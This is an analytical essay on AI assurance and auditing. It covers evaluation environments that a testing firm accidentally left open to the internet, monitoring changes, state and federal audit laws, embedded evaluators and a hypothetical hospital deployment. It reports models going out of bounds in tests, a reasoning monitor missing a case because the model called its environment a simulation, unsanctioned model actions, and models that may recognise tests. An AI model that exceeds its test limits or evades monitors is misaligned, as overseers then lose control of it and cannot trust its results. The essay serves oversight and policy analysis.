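The four developers shared a supplier, Irregular. Each developer has its own security staff, but if none of them tests for an open connection, they don't provide four separate safeguards. All four then depend on Irregular's settings, just as everyone in the Harrow example depended on one PDF. Sharing a supplier also had an advantage, because Anthropic's search led Irregular to look for the same problem in its other customers' tests.

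The public found out much more slowly. On 7 August Martin (2026) reported, in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, that Irregular would not say whether other customers were affected. Irregular later said that it had told the relevant developers in late July, so it presumably knew about Google's case by then. In its own account, published in mid-August, Irregular said that it had waited for "public comments from all relevant customers", although Google did not confirm its case until a month later. Later in the same post, Irregular referred only to "some of the relevant parties". It may have owed its customers confidentiality, but outsiders were still left with an incomplete list for seven weeks.

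### What Irregular says went wrong

Irregular says it made internet access available unintentionally. Most of its account concerns a single scenario, for which its engineers invented a company name. They normally check that such names do not belong to a real company or website, but this time they missed a little-known web domain.

The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who found three different explanations in Irregular's post. Irregular attributes the clash of names to human oversight, then to the domain's obscurity, and then lists among its lessons that people keep registering new domains. One of its remedies, rechecking names before each run, would directly address only the last explanation.

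The name also matters less than the connection, because on a closed network a made-up company could have shared a real company's name without doing harm. Irregular traces the problem to "a single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic says that its first three cases came from three different scenarios, each with an open connection. A badly chosen name in one scenario can't explain the other two cases.

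Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave Bloomberg a more direct explanation on 3 November. He said that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular had corrected this the same day. He also cited time pressure.

Irregular argues that the breaches were hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and because the logs of such tests are full of simulated attacks. Anthropic's figures support this, at least for checks that rely on reading transcripts. Its first three cases involved six runs out of 141,006, so a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4 percent chance of including any of them.

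But finding an open connection doesn't require reading transcripts. Before the first run, somebody could have tried to load an ordinary web page from inside the test environment. If the page loaded, the network was open. A failed attempt would have been weaker evidence, since it shows only that one route is closed, which is why Anthropic's list includes testing every route. Even so, the check would have taken minutes, much like asking OCBC about Wirecard's balances, which EY never did.

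### A plain error and one-way reliance

The record mostly shows a simple error by Irregular. It built the environment but did not set the controls, and nothing in its account suggests that it was relying on its customers to catch the mistake.

Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment, which Irregular had built. Anthropic had spent the spring tightening its internal security, but says this work overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It monitored some high-risk tests as they happened, but for the rest it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

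"Misunderstanding" could mean that each firm thought the other had dealt with the connection, as the SEC and FERC did with Enron's wind farms. It could equally mean that Anthropic asked for a closed network and somebody at Irregular misread the request. The two firms' messages from before the tests would settle this, but neither has released them.

Irregular apparently didn't know that the connection was open, so deception doesn't explain the failure. A financial motive is harder to rule out. The developers are Irregular's customers, it has only about 35 employees, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they will keep working with it. A small firm with a few very large customers has a reason to deliver on time, and Lahav's remark about time pressure makes it plausible that a check was skipped to meet a deadline. That is still different from being paid to ignore a problem, since neither Irregular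 nor the developers had anything to gain from leaving the connection open.

### What changed afterwards

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It soon restarted the ones it ran itself but kept the external ones on hold for several weeks, and on 31 August it announced that they had resumed, Reuters reported. It also paused its riskier training environments, most of which have since restarted. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

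- By default, the test environment has no internet access, and its only outside connection leads to the model. For tests that need the internet, the partner and Anthropic first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds.
- Someone verifies this configuration before every evaluation.
- Before the real runs, the partner has the model look for ways out of the environment, under close human supervision, and confirms that the exercise has a solution.
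- The prompt states the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as claims about the environment.
- A monitor follows each run live. If the run goes out of bounds, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

Replacing the statement "You do not have internet access" with an instruction is a small but sensible change to the prompt, because an instruction still applies when the network is open. The statement is false whenever somebody has set up the network wrongly, and Anthropic had been making it without checking whether it was true.

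The second practice addresses the fault most directly, but Anthropic leaves it vague. It writes that the configuration "should be verified before every evaluation begins", without naming who should do it or requiring the partner to show the result. If the partner checks its own network and reports that it has done so, Anthropic is again relying on the partner's statement, much as WorldCom's underwriters relied on comfort letters. Anthropic could get better evidence by trying to contact one of its own servers from inside the partner's environment. The server's log would be primary evidence, because the partner does not control it.

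Anthropic has also tested its new monitors on the old transcripts. The live monitors caught the problem reliably. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the run would have missed one of the first three cases, because the reasoning described the environment as a simulation and the monitor accepted that description. A network log would have avoided this common-source problem, since it records connections regardless of what the model writes about them.

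Irregular says it has disabled the faulty evaluation, expanded its manual review of test runs and set up an internal team to challenge the company's assumptions. It also plans to document each test's setup with the customer. That would address the misunderstanding directly if both sides check the document against the network. Irregular has promised a white paper on safe testing but had not given a publication date by early November.

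Woodward objected that Irregular's post gave no dates for these steps and named nobody responsible for them. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, was more open about its own trouble that summer. It had deliberately allowed internet access in a test, and ComplexDiscovery says the institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions by the models. The institute also said when it detected them and promised an independent review.

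METR is investigating Anthropic's four cases under an initial eight-week agreement that the two can extend. On 5 November it published a report on Anthropic's research work, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes the report as separate from the investigation. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information, so METR may be able to answer Casar's question about the network logs. Anthropic's description of the agreement does not mention access to Irregular's staff or records, which METR would probably need to find out why nobody set the controls.

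## Assurance of AI deployments by several parties

The developers whose tests went wrong at Irregular could ask Irregular what had happened. The organisations that later buy their models have less direct access to the evidence. For example, a hospital that buys an AI agent (a program that uses a model to carry out tasks with little supervision) will probably never speak to the firm that tested the model.

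The hospital relies instead on assurance, in which a party other than the maker states, with evidence, that a product meets a given standard. In 2026 Illinois and California passed laws on AI audits, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord, and Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators see more of their work. The main audit duties start in 2028 or later, so for now we can judge how the rules are written but not how well they work.

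### A hospital buys an agent

Suppose a hospital called Marlow buys an AI agent that reads a patient's record and drafts a list of medicines for the patient to take home. A doctor approves each list. The developer says the model is safe for this use, and other parties support the claim in different ways.

| Party | What it can see for itself | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its training records, tests and customer complaints | What Marlow's records look like and how closely its doctors read the drafts |
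| Outside evaluator | The model version it receives, and any files the developer shares | That customers get the same version with the same settings |
| Auditor | The developer's written procedures and records of whether staff followed them | That the tests measured the right things |
| Cloud provider | Its own machines and what runs on them | The quality of the drafts |
| Marlow | Its patients' records, the drafts and its doctors' corrections | Everything the four parties above did |
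| Insurer | Marlow's application form and past claims | Marlow's description of the agent and how doctors supervise it |
| Regulator | Published reports and the incidents that companies report | Most of the rest, unless it demands the files |

By the time the insurer writes a policy, everyone above it in the table has approved something, but perhaps nobody has examined the claim itself. The evaluator may have tested whether the model helps people build weapons, the auditor may have confirmed that the developer followed its own procedures, and the cloud provider's security certificate may cover only who can read the data. None of these checks shows whether the agent confuses two similar drug names in the record of a 90-year-old who takes twelve medicines.

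Every document at Marlow could be true and the agent still unsafe, because none of them addresses whether the agent is safe. Marlow is therefore less like Harrow, where everyone's trust rested on one false document, than like Enron's wind farms, where the SEC and FERC each did a defensible job but neither examined the condition that mattered.

When several checkers examine the same thing, a fraud gets through only if all of them miss it, but when each checks a different part of a claim, the claim is sound only if every part is. If a claim has five parts, each 95 percent likely to be sound and independent of the others, the chance that all five are sound is 77 percent. Adding parties who check separate parts gives Marlow more approvals, but it makes the claim safer only if somebody covers a part that nobody had covered before.

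Marlow could test the most important part without anyone's permission. It could run the agent on past discharges and have a pharmacist who has not seen the agent's draft write the correct list. If the agent makes a dangerous error in one case out of 500, a trial of 1,500 discharges has a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one. At five minutes each, the lists would take the pharmacist 125 hours, which is reasonable for a large hospital to spend once but a lot to repeat every time the developer updates the model.

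The doctor who approves each draft is a weaker safeguard than she appears. She reads the agent's answer before forming her own, as nurses do in primed checks, and after a few hundred good drafts she has reason to read faster.

### What the laws require each party to check

The EU AI Act divides duties between the provider, which puts an AI system on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If a system counts as high-risk, the provider must manage its risks, document it and have it assessed against the law's requirements. Providers can assess many kinds of system themselves. Once these rules apply, the deployer's main duties will be to follow the provider's instructions, have competent people oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs.

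So a European Marlow would not have to repeat the provider's tests, just as the underwriters of a bond need not repeat the audit. It would have to monitor the agent in use, where its own evidence is best. The Act also limits reliance on the provider. A deployer that uses a general product for a high-risk purpose its provider did not intend can become responsible for the provider's duties. If Marlow bought a general office assistant and used it for prescribing, it could not rely on the maker's paperwork.

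In the United States, most state rules have relied on what developers publish about themselves. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says the same of California's law on frontier models (the most capable ones), New York's RAISE Act and parts of the EU Act. New York's legislature originally included an audit requirement in the RAISE Act, but it was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is now the only one of the three states that requires independent audits.

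| Rule | Is an outside check compulsory? | Auditor's access | Who pays the auditor | Does an audit protect the developer in court? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Everything reasonably necessary, under security restrictions | The developer | No |
| California SB 813 | No | Not specified | The assessed company may | A court can take it into account |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | Not specified, but the report must list gaps | The audited company may | Not addressed |
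| New York RAISE Act | No | None | Nobody | No |
| White House accord | Pledged, not compulsory | Not settled | Not settled | No |

### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train very large models. Each developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks. It must also hire an independent auditor each year to report whether it has "substantially complied" with the section of the act that sets these duties.

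The developer writes the framework, so a framework that promises little can pass easily. A financial auditor also checks a document that management wrote, but does so against accounting rules set by others. The same section also forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and a strict auditor might conclude that it has to test those statements too. But the act's requirements for the report focus on compliance and internal controls, and a developer choosing between auditors may prefer the one that reads the section more narrowly.

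Marlow would learn little from even the strictest audit. The act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons, certain unsupervised attacks or crimes, or a model evading control. Wrong doses that harm patients one at a time would almost certainly not count. A hospital manager could easily miss this when reading that a developer has passed its annual safety audit.

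The text is fairly strong on access. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer may restrict copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read the files on the developer's premises. These limits have a good reason, since the files could help an attacker, but an auditor without a copy will find it harder to defend an unwelcome finding later.

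The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The act forbids making the fee depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. These rules are sensible, but they wouldn't have solved the main problem at Enron, where Andersen's partners could fear losing the client even if their fee didn't depend on a clean opinion. The act contains nothing like the Sarbanes-Oxley rule that puts the board's audit committee in charge of hiring the auditor.

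The state depends on the auditor almost as much as the public does. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency. If these offices ask for access to the report, the developer may still make the permitted redactions. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, but the act sets no penalty for a careless auditor. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

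A clean audit gives the developer no immunity. The only safe harbour is for a developer that follows a federal standard Illinois has designated, and that standard must require comparable audits. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the equivalent provisions in California and New York cover only incident reporting. The firm also thinks the audit requirement leaves Illinois more exposed to a federal challenge than the other two states. A good audit might still help a developer indirectly, because the ban on misleading statements exempts those made reasonably and in good faith.

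The act protects safety employees who report dangers to state or federal authorities or to certain colleagues, but not those who report them to the auditor. This omission could matter more than the size of the fines. Employees exposed more of the large American frauds than auditors did, and an auditor who doesn't know which files to ask for needs an employee to tell them.

### California's two laws

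On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills that regulate the people who check AI systems, but neither requires a developer to hire one. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents SB 813 as a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments. Under the bill's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate an AI system in the state. CIO Dive noted when Newsom signed the bills that companies could already pay for independent testing.

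SB 813 adds a state designation for expert auditors, which it calls independent verification organisations. By 2028, a state agency must set criteria for them and procedures for suspending them. The auditors may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess if the fees don't depend on the result.

If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the law also makes the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This covers the use of a system as well as its development, so Marlow could presumably cite the developer's audit if a patient sued. The wording doesn't mention the audit's result, though any competent lawyer would ask about it.

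This seems a better rule than a full safe harbour, which would lead developers to shop for the easiest auditor and leave hospitals no reason to test anything. But if an audit carried no legal weight, few companies would pay for one voluntarily. Judge Cote applied a similar rule to the comfort letters at WorldCom.

SB 813 also requires the agency to avoid duplication where practicable by accepting audits done for similar requirements elsewhere. A developer could use one audit in both Illinois and California. That saves money, but anyone counting state-recognised audits should check whether the two states are relying on the same one.

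The companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors who check AI systems for compliance with state law. They must register from 2029 and may not audit their own work (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), a rule that would have kept Andersen from auditing the Raptors it had helped to design. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version only forbids people working on the audit to seek or accept such a job during it. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's standards.

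The most useful clause in AB 1405 requires the audit report to describe the limits of the audit, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and "any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access". If EY's opinions on Wirecard had included such a description, readers would have learned that nobody had asked the bank. But the auditor gives the report to the company it audited, so a customer like Marlow will see the list of gaps only if the company shares it. Marlow could ask for the whole report as a condition of buying.

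Registration is weak evidence of quality. Auditors write their own descriptions of their services and methods, and the agency must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement. Buyers may overlook that statement and rely too heavily on the registry, as mortgage servicers did with investors' lists of approved law firms.

### The White House accord and the federal review

In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, six AI companies agreed to four layers of checks. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out the layers:

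1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and tries to ensure that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and makes sure that the company acts on them.

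The fourth layer, the committee, is the best part of the design because it is supposed to hear from the outside evaluator as well as from managers. Enron's directors learned about Fastow's partnerships mainly from Enron's managers. The committee would still have to act on what it heard, and Enron's directors did little when they heard Andersen's warnings.

The first three layers all examine the same controls, so they could in principle catch one another's mistakes, but they could also rely on the same source. If the internal team summarizes the monitoring records and the evaluator works from that summary, the second and third layers will fail together. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord names no common auditor and prescribes no testing method, and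 the companies are to meet regularly to develop standards.

The federal government also wants to look at models itself. An executive order of 2 June encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The shorter period leaves less time for testing, but the larger difficulty for a buyer is that the government had still not published its framework for these reviews on 9 September, when the advocacy group ARI (2026) and its co-signers wrote to the president urging him to release it.

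Marlow should give the review no weight until buyers know what the reviewers examine. Madoff's investors took comfort from SEC examinations without knowing what the examiners had checked.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators have traditionally received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Testing the model cannot reveal the many risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

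Apollo had been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, so it stood to gain if developers accepted this argument. The second reason is still convincing, because an auditor who received a company's products but not its ledgers could not assess its accounts.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. The two companies have since moved at different speeds. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture and talking to other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they examine and not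 to depend on it financially or operationally.

Anthropic's main argument is that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Instead, an insider who has seen the evidence can tell the public what follows from it. A financial auditor does roughly the same job, and both arrangements share a weakness, because the public must judge them without seeing the evidence.

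Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that METR's team of six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners, and Krell replied that large banks get whole teams of them, with rotating staff and decades of practice. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. His objection is fair if readers take METR's reports as a verdict on the whole company, but weaker if METR picks a few important claims and tests them properly, as Tricolor's lenders could have done with a sample of ten loans.

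Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends something close to this. It proposes that the developer state specific safety claims, which the evaluator tries to verify or falsify and reports on publicly. If a claim such as "our monitors cover every internal use of the model" were false, an evaluator with the right access could demonstrate it, which is not the case for a claim as broad as "our models are safe." Apollo calls its principles a minimal starting point and warns that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if nobody acts on their findings.

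OpenAI had a rougher start. In October it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account and said it was finalising contracts with assessors. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but if employees believe that talking to an evaluator could get them fired, the evaluator will hear less from them, whatever access its contract grants.

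On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo, METR and the research company Goodfire, for a first phase of embedded evaluations. OpenAI presented this as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that this is plausible and praises the choice of partners. But he argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-like access Altman pledged on 12 September, and hopes the first phase will lead to it.

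METR now works with both companies, so it can compare their practices, which nobody did with Tricolor's lenders. But a blind spot in METR's methods could affect its conclusions about both companies, so two favourable reports from METR are weaker evidence than two from evaluators who use different methods.

Most evaluators are small nonprofits, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that somebody has to find a workable way to pay for their work. Evaluators paid by developers would be tempted to go easy on their clients, as Andersen was with Enron. Donor funding may leave them freer to criticise, but with too few evaluators to check much.

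### What a buyer could borrow from finance

Marlow can use the same precautions that would have protected Harrow's lenders. The simplest is to get evidence directly from whoever produced it. If the developer forwards a summary of an evaluation, Marlow can ask the evaluator for its report and confirm which version it tested and when. The developer may refuse permission for an innocent reason, such as confidentiality, but Marlow then knows that it has only the developer's word.

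It can also break "safe for this use" into smaller claims and name one person or firm responsible for each. The volunteer's dilemma suggests that when everyone is responsible for checking a claim, it may go unchecked. The record of the Irregular tests still doesn't show who was supposed to confirm that the network was closed.

| Part of the claim | Who could answer for it | Evidence Marlow could get directly |
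|---|---|---|
| Marlow is running the version that the evaluator tested | Developer | A version record from the cloud provider |
| That version did well in outside tests | Evaluator | The full report, sent by the evaluator |
| Drafts are accurate for Marlow's patients | Marlow's chief pharmacist | The trial on 1,500 past discharges |
| Doctors catch the errors that remain | Marlow's medical director | Errors planted in practice drafts |
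| Marlow will hear about changes to the model | Developer | A contract term, and the cloud provider's version record |

The last column shows how much of the work Marlow has to do. Two of the five claims concern its own patients and staff, and no audit of the developer could establish either. A small clinic could not afford all of this work, but it might reasonably rely on a larger hospital's trial if the hospital published its method and had similar patients.

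Marlow should then report the limits of its testing along with the conclusion. It could tell its insurer that it tested version 4 on adult patients in June, and that it has no evidence about children or later versions. An insurer that is told only that the system was "tested" will probably assume the tests covered more. The developer should be just as clear about limits in its statements to Marlow, and AB 1405's list of gaps is a good model for both.

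### Where the comparison with accounts breaks down

An accountant gives an opinion that accounts follow a known set of rules, and a second accountant can check them against the same rules. AI auditors have few such rules. At a hearing on AB 1405, reported by Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging an AI auditor's quality. She warned that a registry would encourage inconsistent audits and breed distrust. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, who supported the bill, replied that businesses "would not work without audited financial statements".

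Both have a point. The law partly supports Bennett's, because it requires auditors to follow recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". But waiting also has a drawback, since auditors learn what to standardise partly by doing audits. Until standards exist, a buyer can learn very little from the word "audited" and has to read what the auditor did.

Models also change, so a test of one version may not hold for the next. Even the same version can act differently when somebody changes its instructions or connects it to a new database. By contrast, a bank's confirmation that Harrow held 100 million on 31 December stays true of that date, and the lender can ask again in June. Illinois requires an audit once a year, while developers may release several models in that time. It also requires a new public report for each "substantially modified" model, but the developer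 describes in its own framework how it decides what counts. A buyer therefore needs notice of model changes more than an annual certificate.

The largest difference from the financial cases is that no outside party keeps a record of whether a model is safe. Wirecard's balances could have been checked with OCBC, and Madoff's shares with DTC. Evaluators of AI have to produce the evidence themselves by testing, and if a model can recognise tests, a good result may not show how it behaves in a hospital. The evaluator is then more like an auditor whose documents are chosen by the finance director than a radiologist reading an X-ray, even if nobody at the developer intends to deceive.

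Outsiders hold records that can help check some narrower claims. A cloud provider independent of the developer can confirm which version ran on a given day and, from its network logs, what an agent connected to. If the developer hosts the model, Marlow loses that source and depends on the developer again.

Marlow also has a kind of record that Wirecard's lenders lacked. Its pharmacists can see which drafts doctors corrected, and its ward staff can see which patients came back. The developer doesn't control these records and can't see them unless Marlow shares them. But the records arrive late, when a patient may already have taken the wrong dose, and a single hospital may see too few cases to notice a rare error. Hospitals that use the same agent could pool their records, but Tricolor's rival lenders could also have compared their loan lists, and nobody was responsible for doing so.
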